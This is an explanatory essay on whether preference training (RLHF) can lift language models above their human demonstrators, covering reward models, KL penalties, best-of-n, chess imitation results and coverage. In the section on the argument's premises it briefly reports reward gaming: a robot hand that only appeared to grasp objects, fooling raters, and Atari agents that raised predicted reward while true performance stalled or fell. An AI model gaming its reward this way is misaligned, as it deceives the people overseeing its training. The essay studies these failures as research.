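# Why judging output quality is easier than demonstrating it, and whether preference training can surpass human demonstrations

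## What is the argument that judging beats demonstrating?

To make a raw large language model useful, developers have people write examples for it to copy and say which of several outputs they prefer. Training on preferences is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes as the dominant technique for fitting models to human goals. One argument for RLHF is that people can often recognise good work they could not have produced. If that holds for the work language models do, a model trained on people's judgements could become better than the people whose examples it first copied.

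*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) prints a Reddit post with two summaries, one by the young man who wrote the post and one by a model. He has his first ever date tomorrow. He had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates. He and the new girl will cycle half an hour to the beach, and he wants tips on what to bring and do. His own summary describes a first date after three years in a relationship and adds that he is terrified. The model's summary describes his first ever date, mentions the cycling and asks for tips. The paper judges a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who reads nothing else. A reader can check both summaries against the post in a minute and notice that the man's sounds as if a long relationship has just ended. The same reader might well have written something similar if asked to summarize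 the post in a few dozen words.

### Two kinds of data, four steps of training

The man's summary is a demonstration, which is an output a person produces for a model to copy, and the man is the demonstrator. The reader's verdict is a comparison, which is a judgment about which of two outputs to the same prompt is better, and the reader is a rater. A rater may not be able to do the task.

Developers usually train a model on demonstrations first and comparisons later. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of human writing, so it reproduces the patterns in that writing, including bad ones. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, developers then adjust the model to give high probability to a set of demonstrations. Next, they sample outputs, ask raters to compare them, and train a reward model, which gives any output a score that predicts the raters'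 preferences. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from the imitation model by adding a component that outputs a single number. In the last step, preference training, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce outputs with high scores. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new model's outputs and repeat the process. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

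When a task has a checkable answer, as in mathematics or code with tests, developers can reward correctness without asking for anyone's opinion. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better.

### From comparisons to a score

The reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of output A. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

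$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater picks A. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Only differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary (Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

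Training infers scores from raters' choices. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, so a surprising choice pulls the two scores together much harder than an expected one pushes them apart. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that one answer in ten is a coin toss, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent numerical scores.

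The formula assumes that one number can represent a preference, and Lambert doubts this. Helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste all go into the same score, and people's preferences shift with context and framing. A rater can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no set of scores fits all three choices.

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n, which means sampling n outputs from the model, scoring them all, and keeping the one that scores highest. The model doesn't change, so all of the gain comes from selection.

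KL divergence measures how much preference training changes the model. It is the average, over outputs the trained model produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability after training and its probability before. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the trained model's outputs are all twice as probable as they were. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of each output's log-ratio from its reward. This penalty discourages the model from producing only one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

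Studies usually report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one source's outputs to another's, with 50% as parity. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports a win rate of 51.0%, give or take 5 points, against human summaries, and calls the two on a par. But Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, finds that most preference comparisons have small margins and far too few judgements to detect them, so an inconclusive result often reflects a small study rather than equal quality.

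### Where the argument came from

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. Their best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The robot began by moving at random. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one closer to a backflip. The team trained a reward model to predict these choices, used reinforcement learning to move the robot towards higher predicted reward, and showed the person new clips. After 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, adds that the team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a much less elegant flip.

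The backflip experiment is a weaker test of whether judging beats demonstrating than its fame suggests. The researchers compared clip-ranking with a reward written in code, not with demonstrations. They also gave the feedback themselves, whereas contractors had judged most of the standard robot tasks. And although a person cannot supply the robot's motor commands, they can show the movement easily enough. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes a simulated agent that learned to backflip from one video plus human ratings.

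*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) places the backflip in the middle of three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, people can demonstrate the task, such as picking up a block with a gripper. They can judge a backflip in an unfamiliar body but cannot demonstrate it. The hardest level consists of behaviours and answers that people cannot judge without help.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) then explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Their reason is credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a result. A demonstrator has to solve this problem to choose the right actions, while an evaluator can judge the result and leave the rest to the learning algorithm. They noted an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging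 the answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. They argued that judging becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce.

### Three premises

Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. Raters rank outputs better than demonstrators write them. That is, they tend to pick the better of two outputs even when both are beyond what they would have written.
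2. The model sometimes produces an output that is better than a typical demonstration.
3. Training on the rankings can make such outputs frequent.

So the model's ordinary output can exceed the average demonstrator's.

Much of the support for the first premise is testimony. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open model, says that annotators can usefully compare answers that are better than they could write themselves, much as people who cannot paint can criticise a painting. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same claim, relying on Llama 2, and Lambert calls judging "far easier" than generating. "Easier" can mean that judging takes less effort or that it is more accurate, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who taught a robot by answering preference questions reported a physical demand of 3.8, against 31.7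 for people who moved the robot's arm by hand. That is a large saving in effort, but it doesn't show whether their choices were good.

Random disagreement among raters would not defeat the premise, because if the better output wins even 60% of the votes, enough votes will reveal it. In the summarisation study, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. But the premise would fail if raters chose at chance, or reliably chose the worse output, once the work rose above their own level. OpenAI reported an early case of the latter, in which a robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

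The second premise would fail if a competent judge went through a large sample of the model's outputs and found almost none better than a typical demonstration. The sample need not come from the start of training, though. The randomly moving Hopper produced nothing like a backflip, but comparisons between its failed attempts led to better ones. The premise requires a series of improvements that a rater can see. Christiano and colleagues describe one in Enduro, an Atari driving game in which random play rarely gets past another car. Raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting agent did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's real score.

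Evidence that training raises the score while true quality stays flat or falls would count against the third premise. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all their comparisons early and then froze the reward model. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, so rallies went on endlessly. Leike and colleagues reproduce a similar Atari result in which predicted reward rises while the game score falls sharply. Both failures involve a frozen reward model, and fresh comparisons during training can correct such errors. Fully refuting the premise would require showing the same divergence under modest optimisation while raters are still giving feedback.

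All three premises use the word "better", and the argument is only interesting if the word means something other than "preferred by raters". Otherwise, the first premise is true by definition and the conclusion is only that raters like the model's work. This distinction has mattered in practice. Stiennon and colleagues report that an earlier project produced summaries that its labellers rated highly but its researchers thought were fairly poor.

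### Three senses of "surpass"

The claim that preference training can surpass human demonstrations has three versions, and people often cite evidence for the modest one to support the others.

The modest claim is that the model beats the average demonstrator. Llama 2 gives a reason to expect this, which is that even proficient annotators write unevenly. A model that copies them also learns their worst writing, but comparisons quickly teach the reward model to score that writing low. A model could beat the average just by consistently avoiding such writing. Imitation alone may achieve some of this, since Irving and colleagues grant that it can remove unsystematic errors. In the summarisation study, raters preferred the model's summaries to those of the Reddit posters. This supports only the modest claim, because the posters were ordinary users summarising their own posts.

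A stronger claim is that the model beats the best demonstrator. Llama 2 also makes this claim, arguing that the skill of the best annotators limits imitation, while a model in preference training may write things that even they would not have thought of. This requires the first premise to hold even when raters compare two outputs that are both better than anything a person supplied. A fair test would compare the model's answer with the best human answer to each prompt, because beating the typical answer would not establish the stronger claim.

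The third claim is that the model goes beyond anything a person could recognise as good. The three premises don't support it, because the first fails by definition. AlphaGo's Move 37, which Leike and colleagues cite, turned the game, but no human would have recommended it, and raters would probably have preferred a conventional move. The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton say there is an "impenetrable ceiling" on any agent whose rewards come from people judging its actions in advance, as quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a set of notes on their essay. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call some tasks "beyond human scale", such as economic policy and the security of a large computer network, because no single person can perform them or take in enough to judge how well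 an agent is doing.

The height of that ceiling depends on what the rater sees. Irving and colleagues point out that a person would have to be roughly as strong as AlphaZero, a later Go program, to judge one of its moves. But even a novice can count the score of a finished game.

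## How good can a model get by copying people?

Raters' ability to judge outputs limits preference training. A model that only copies demonstrations has a different limit, which depends on the people who wrote them. If imitation alone could beat the best demonstrator, a preference-trained model beating that demonstrator would be weak evidence that rankings help.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word to describe a model that scores higher than every person it learned from. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model that copies those people perfectly cannot do this, and show that a small change in how the model picks its answers can make it possible.

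### A perfect copy is an average

Suppose k people write answers, and person i gives answer y to prompt x with probability f_i(y|x). Each of them is equally likely to answer any given prompt. The training data then follow the mixture

$$\bar f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

Imitation minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to each demonstration. For a model f, it splits into two parts:

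$$H(\bar f, f) = H(\bar f) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar f \,\|\, f)$$

The first part measures how unpredictable the people's answers are, and training can't change it. The second is the KL divergence between the mixture and the model, which is zero only when the two are identical. So with unlimited data and perfect training, the model matches the mixture. If eight people in ten would name Bern as the capital of Switzerland and two would name Zurich, the model will name Zurich a fifth of the time.

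Now give every answer a quality score, and write R(f) for the average score of f's answers. To compute it, one multiplies each answer's score by its probability and adds up the results, so averaging the probabilities also averages the scores:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model that copies three people who score 50, 60 and 70 scores 60. This only matches the average demonstrator, so it wouldn't support even the modest claim that a model can beat one.

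### Low temperature works like a vote

The proof assumes the model samples from its unmodified distribution, but developers often lower the temperature first. At temperature τ, a sampler raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% become about 81%, 14% and 5%. At temperatures near zero, the model gives its most probable answer almost every time.

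In the mixture, an answer's probability is the share of demonstrators who would give it, so choosing the most probable answer amounts to a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at a sufficiently low temperature beats the best demonstrator if and only if this vote does. This can work even with a single demonstrator, because if that person is usually right and makes mistakes at random, their most probable answer is the correct one.

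If three demonstrators are each right on 60% of questions, independently of one another, ordinary sampling scores 60%. A majority vote can score higher. All three are right on 21.6% of questions and exactly two are right on 43.2%, so the correct answer has a majority 64.8% of the time. On another 28.8%, only one is right. If the other two always give the same wrong answer on these questions, the vote scores 64.8% overall. If they always give different wrong answers, there is a three-way tie, and breaking it at random gets a third of these questions right, which raises the score to 74.4%. But if all three share a misconception and give the same wrong answer to the same 40% of questions, the vote scores 60%, the same as ordinary sampling.

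Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each demonstrator is right 40% of the time and their wrong answers coincide, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2%. If the wrong answers never coincide, voting raises it to 49.6%.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took this last case much further in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They built a web of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each got a random share of the facts right and the rest wrong. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on short paragraphs generated by these experts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model's most probable answers were over 80% accurate. When answers were sampled at temperature 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

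### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on human chess games, where skill is easy to measure. They drew on about a billion games from Lichess, a free chess site, and trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models weren't given the rules or a picture of the board. The team rated the models by having them play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

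At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed it at all.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. In some positions the gain was more than 5 points. The model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. One would expect this if weak players mostly play sensibly and blunder at different moments.

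An earlier chess project showed the same effect. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine models in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, each trained to copy Lichess players at a different level. Each model plays above the level of the players it copies. The team compares the weakest model to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out. But when a person makes a terrible blunder, the models predict that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time, so some blunders are common enough to survive the averaging.

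Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model capped at 1500 failed because its training data were not diverse enough. In their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy version of one rated 2000. To check, they measured how varied the moves were in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, and found that variety fell with each higher cap. *Chessformer* (2026) likewise describes weak players' moves as so inconsistent that accuracy in predicting them seems to level off at about 50%.

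Another possible explanation is that a model of this size can't play above 1500 without seeing the board. The two successful models reached about the same level despite their different caps, and the third did not exceed it. *Chessformer* notes that earlier models have struggled to copy strong play, and that their developers often added search (looking ahead through possible moves) to compensate. The diversity measure covers only common positions, mainly openings and endgames, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right. Training a larger model under the same cap would help to distinguish them.

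Some of the excess strength may also come from ignoring time pressure. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) argues that a model with no information about the remaining time plays too strongly in the situations where people are hurried and play worst. A person's rating reflects the mistakes they make under time pressure, but a model that averages over hurried and unhurried moves may avoid many of them.

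### When mistakes are shared

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how badly a majority vote can do when voters make the same mistakes. It tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The result doesn't measure how often human demonstrators make the same mistakes, and language models may share more mistakes than people do because they learn from much the same text. For people, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites a finding that groups whose members' judgements are less correlated are more accurate, even after controlling for each member's accuracy.

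When a single model makes different mistakes on different attempts, voting among its answers can improve accuracy. Self-consistency samples many worked solutions to a problem and keeps the most common final answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts that this raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper attributes the gain to attempts going wrong at different steps. In its formula, voting gives no benefit when mistakes are perfectly correlated.

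### Specialists, and questions nobody has answered

The proof also assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every prompt, which is false of most human writing. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each scores 60% on an even mix. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that copies them perfectly is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time, so it beats both of them without any voting.

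Abreu and colleagues give the general condition. Let a and b be two experts, let r_a(x) and r_b(x) be the quality of their answers to question x, and let g(a|x) and g(b|x) be the probabilities that each of them is the one who answers it in the data. For plain imitation to beat both experts, it must be true that

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

People who answer a question better must, on the whole, write more about it than others do. In a second experiment with simulated experts, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model still came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better when the experts kept more closely to subjects they knew.

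Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that the condition can fail. On conspiracy theories or astrology, the people who write the most may know the least, and a faithful copy would do worse than the average person. He also suspects that fine-tuning on demonstrations may make a model worse at drawing on what specialists wrote, because the model learns to predict a small group of hired writers who are not experts.

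The averaging argument still partly applies to the 78% model, which is less reliable than the lawyer on legal questions. Cunningham distinguishes several grades of superhuman performance, the most demanding of which is to beat the best person on each question, not just the person with the best overall score. He argues that reducing noise and combining specialists can easily produce the lower grades, but that the highest takes something more. One candidate is knowledge that people use when they judge but can't put into words, which is also how he explains why training on ratings differs from copying.

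Imitation might also reach this grade on questions that nobody in the training data has answered. The averaging proof doesn't cover these, since it applies only to prompts that the training data could contain. Abreu and colleagues tested a small case. A one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 learned facts from separate experts, then answered questions that no single expert could, because each required combining facts from two of them. For example, it had to name the capital of the country where a person was born. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a shortcut that guesses based on which words tend to occur together. It got more than 60% right when it wrote out the intermediate step first.

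How far this extends is in dispute. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that human data is not the main constraint, because predicting what people write requires understanding the world they write about. It gives the example of Tycho Brahe, whose records of the planets allowed Johannes Kepler to find laws that Brahe never found. Cunningham imagines a language model that has learned such a pattern from astronomical records. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model might answer as an astronomer of the time would, mistakes included, but it might give the true position if asked to complete a sentence reporting where someone observed Venus on that date. He knew of no clear case, however, in which a language model had surpassed people in this way. Zhang and colleagues also say that their chess results are not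 evidence that a model can find solutions an expert could not.

### Writing has no majority answer

Voting works only when people give the same answer, as they do for the capital of Switzerland but rarely for a summary or a letter. Suppose 100 people each write one line to a bereaved friend. Ten write the same stock phrase, and the other 90 each write something different and mostly better. A model that copies these people will give the stock phrase ten times the probability of any other line. At temperature 1 it will usually write something better than the stock phrase, so lowering the temperature to near zero makes it worse, because it then writes the stock phrase every time.

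Treating lines with the same meaning as one answer would help a little, but it would still select the most common sentiment, which may not be the best. A judge who reads several samples and picks the best can choose a line that only one person in 100 would have written.

Language models also pick one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a low temperature favours the most common next token without comparing whole letters. The language test in *Transcendence* avoids this difficulty by using SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages with short answers. Lower temperatures improved the scores of several models. This is evidence that voting helps when there is one correct phrase to find, but it doesn't show how much voting helps with longer writing.

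### Choosing what to copy is already judging

Developers can also raise the limit by copying only good demonstrations, but the gain then depends on judging which ones are good as well as on imitation. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, started with 7.95 billion Lichess games and kept 1.07 billion, all between players rated at least 1800. He dropped games that ended because a player ran out of time, and cut each remaining game once the player to move had less than 15 seconds left. The model scored 1837 on a scale set by a chess engine, which is not comparable with Lichess ratings. Further training on players rated 2200 or more raised its score to 1890. That gain is modest, since a rating measured over 1,000 games has a margin of error of about 30 points either way. Here the judgement came from wins and losses, which determine the players' ratings.

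How well imitation works depends heavily on which demonstrations are selected. On a robot sweeping task in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026), plain imitation scored 53.3 when 22.7% of the selected demonstrations came from true experts, and 72.7 when 51.9% did.

Developers can also keep every demonstration and label each one by quality. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, an earlier model that learned from recorded attempts, each labeled with its score. When asked for a high score, it could do better than the best attempt in its data.

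Some methods seem not to need a judge. *REALM* (2026) estimates each annotator's expertise from their identity and answers alone, and *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) learns a scoring model from unlabelled demonstrators of mixed skill. REALM treats each answer as a blend of the best answer and a random guess, with more guessing from less expert annotators. Under that assumption, mistakes are scattered at random, so agreement is a sign of expertise. If the novices shared a misconception, REALM could presumably mistake them for the experts, and a vote would have the same problem.

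Judgement can even shape a demonstration while a person is giving it. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) chose robot tasks that skilled operators almost always fail by remote control, such as carrying a plate of round tomatoes without spilling any. The operators could easily say what went wrong, for example that the plate had tilted too far. Filters that blocked or softened such movements raised the success rate from 0–10% to 70–90%, which provided successful demonstrations for robots to copy. A coding agent wrote the filters from a description of the task and revised them using recordings, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the operators could have specified them. Still, it shows that knowing what to avoid can produce good demonstrations where skill alone does not. Robots trained on successes and partly corrected failures did better than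 those trained on successes alone, though they also had more training data.

### Copying answers without the knowledge behind them

So far we have assumed that the model learns perfectly and is limited only by how good its demonstrators are. Goldberg (2023) describes a problem that occurs even when every demonstration is correct, and credits the core of the argument to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI.

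Suppose a developer trains a model on the correct answer to a factual question. If the model already learned the fact in pretraining, imitation teaches it to use that fact. If not, the model may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but not much use. Or it may learn a more general habit of answering confidently, whether or not it has the relevant knowledge. The developer can't easily avoid this, because nobody has a list of the facts the model has learned. Goldberg applies the same warning to models that copy the outputs of GPT models, since the copying model and the GPT model have probably learned different facts. The problem doesn't arise in the same way when the answer is in a text the model has been given.

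Goldberg says that the argument "provably holds", but this is too strong. Whether a model memorises the unfamiliar answer or learns to invent others is an empirical question about how it generalises. Two recent studies bear on the broader worry that copying can transfer the form of an answer without the ability behind it:

- *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) trained the same student models on about 8,100 successful command-line sessions from each of several teacher models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the teachers at the tasks, and its sessions made the worst training data. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the weakest teacher at the tasks but produced the best students.
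- *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) had students copy different teachers' answers to identical prompts. The strongest teacher scored 27.0 and its student 19.7, the lowest of all the students, while a teacher of middling strength produced the best one at 22.8. The weakest student had picked up its teacher's length of reasoning but not its performance.

Neither study measured whether the students made up facts, so neither confirms Goldberg's specific claim. The students might have done badly because the strongest teachers' work was hard to learn from. But the results show that imitation in practice can fall well short of what the averaging argument allows.

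Goldberg's remedy is to let the model write its own answers and then score them. Invented answers will mostly be wrong and score badly, so the model should learn to rely on what it knows or to admit that it doesn't know. The scores have to make admitting ignorance better than guessing when the model is unsure. If a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −2, then answering has a positive expected score only when the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Goldberg notes that such a scheme is hard to get right, and that a model may learn to say "I don't know" too often.

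A developer could keep using imitation by quizzing the model first and writing "I don't know" as the demonstration for each question it gets wrong. But someone would have to mark the quiz, so this method, like training on scored answers, works only if whoever does the scoring can recognise an invented answer.

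## How does a ranking signal lift a model above its demonstrators?

Scoring a model's own answers helps only if the scores are right often enough. A simple model of quality gives an idea of how often they need to be right.

Suppose each output has a single quality score, and the demonstrators' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About one demonstration in six scores above 1, and one in 44 scores above 2. A model that imitates the demonstrators perfectly has the same distribution of scores.

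### Picking the best of n

With a perfect judge, the best-of-n output has an average quality of 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64, so it already beats the average demonstration.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n beats the starting model at most n/(n+1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. If we add one fresh output from the starting model to the 16 samples, each of the 17 is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one beats all the others only one time in 17. In the bell-curve model, the same calculation applies if the fresh output is a demonstration.

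Real judges make mistakes. Let the judge's score S be a mixture of the true quality Q and random noise E, which follows the same bell curve as Q but is unrelated to it:

$$S = \rho Q + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,E$$

Here ρ is the correlation between score and quality, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who scores at random. Outputs with a score of s have an average quality of ρs, so picking the highest-scoring output gains ρ times as much quality as it would with a perfect judge.

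It is easier to measure how often a judge picks the better of two random outputs. The difference between their scores and the difference between their qualities also have a correlation of ρ, and a standard result gives the chance that the two differences have the same sign:

$$P(\text{judge picks the better output}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

A judge who is right on 75% of random pairs has a ρ of about 0.71 and gains about 1.25 from 16 samples, more than a perfect judge gains from 4. Most of this judge's mistakes are between outputs of similar quality, where picking the worse one lowers quality only slightly.

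Even a judge who is right only 60% of the time has a ρ of 0.31 and gains 0.55 from 16 samples. If nine such judges make independent errors, the average of their scores is right almost 75% of the time. A reward model trained on many people's comparisons can benefit from the same averaging, so it can be more accurate than any one of those people.

An unreliable judge is therefore enough, as long as its errors are unrelated to quality and it has many samples to compare. More samples don't help if the judge systematically prefers worse work, because they give it more bad outputs to choose from.

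By the same arithmetic, it is harder to beat the best human answer to each prompt. If 16 demonstrators each write an answer and a perfect judge picks the best, the chosen answer has an average quality of 1.77. With the 75% judge, the model needs about 100 samples to match that average.

### Training the model towards high scores

Best-of-n needs n samples for every answer. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model so that a single sample tends to score well. If π₀ is the starting model, r(y) the score of output y, and β the strength of the KL penalty, the goal and its exact solution are:

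$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The solution multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With β = 1, if one output scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 2.7. An output that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its score.

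In the bell-curve model, the scores start with a density proportional to exp(−s²/2). Multiplying by exp(s/β) gives:

$$e^{-s^2/2}\,e^{s/\beta} \propto e^{-(s-1/\beta)^2/2}$$

This is the same bell curve, moved up by 1/β. Its KL divergence from the original is 1/(2β²), so the average score rises by √(2·KL) and true quality rises by

$$\text{gain} = \rho\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

For example, β = 0.5 raises the average score by 2, with a KL divergence of 2 nats. With the 75% judge, this raises true quality by 1.41. Doubling the gain takes four times the KL divergence.

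In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves that no training method can raise the average score by more than this for a given KL divergence, as long as very high scores are no more common in the starting model than under a bell curve. Training can exceed this limit if the starting model produces very high-scoring outputs more often than that.

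Best-of-n also introduces KL divergence, since the outputs it keeps follow a different distribution from those the model produces. The usual formula for this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.84 nats for n = 16. Beirami and colleagues show that this is an upper bound. If a model has only two possible outputs, each with a probability of one half, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the model rarely produces the same output twice, as with long answers, and exact in the bell-curve model.

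| Samples (n) | Gain, perfect judge | Gain, 75% judge | KL cost in nats | Gain from ideal reinforcement learning at the same KL, 75% judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 3.17 | 1.78 |

Reinforcement learning does slightly better in the table because the last column assumes it finds the exact solution. In practice it often doesn't, and Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n achieved a better win rate for a given KL divergence.

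### What the gain depends on

The bell curve has no upper end, so the model always has some chance of producing an output better than any given level, but a real language model may have almost no chance of producing a particular proof or a working program. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) calls the probability that a pretrained model gives to high-quality responses "coverage", and argues that coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n and later training to succeed. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 16 samples will include a solution only 1.6% of the time, and an even chance of finding one takes about 700 samples.

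Low coverage also slows reinforcement learning. A common method samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards those that do better than the group's average. With groups of eight and a success rate of one in 1,000, only about one group in 125 contains a success. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, the model learns nothing from the other groups. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that a model learns a new action after training on a certain number of groups in which that action won. Researchers can calculate this number before training, and it held across different learning rates and model sizes.

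Comparisons can avoid part of this problem. A right-or-wrong reward gives eight failures the same score, but a rater may be able to say which came closest, as with the Hopper robot's early attempts at a backflip.

The judge also has to stay accurate as the outputs change. The 75% judge makes errors about as large as the variation in quality between outputs. If training halves that variation and the judge's errors stay the same size, its accuracy falls to 65%, and the gain from 16 samples falls from 1.25 to 0.39. A reward model also may not have been trained on outputs like the new ones. Mroueh shows that if the reward model increasingly overestimates quality as the model being trained moves away from its starting point, the limit on the true gain falls below the square-root formula.

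Fresh comparisons can correct some of these errors and also make larger gains practical. Suppose developers train the model until its outputs are as good on average as those the 75% judge picked from 16 samples, and vary as much as the old ones. The model's average quality is now 1.25. If the judge is still right on 75% of pairs, a second round of 16 samples raises that average to 2.50. Reaching 2.50 in a single round would take the same judge close to 3,000 samples per prompt.

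### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

In the bell-curve model, training makes the better outputs more common but never creates a new kind of output. Researchers call this sharpening, and they disagree about whether reinforcement learning does anything more for real language models.

Sharpening is enough to beat the average demonstrator, as the arithmetic above shows. The dispute matters more for the claim that a model can beat the best demonstrator, because a model that only sharpens can't exceed the best outputs it could already produce. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program checks the answers and makes few mistakes, so these experiments mainly test the effect of coverage.

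The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 5% of the time, and the trained model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Training raised pass@1 from 12.5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

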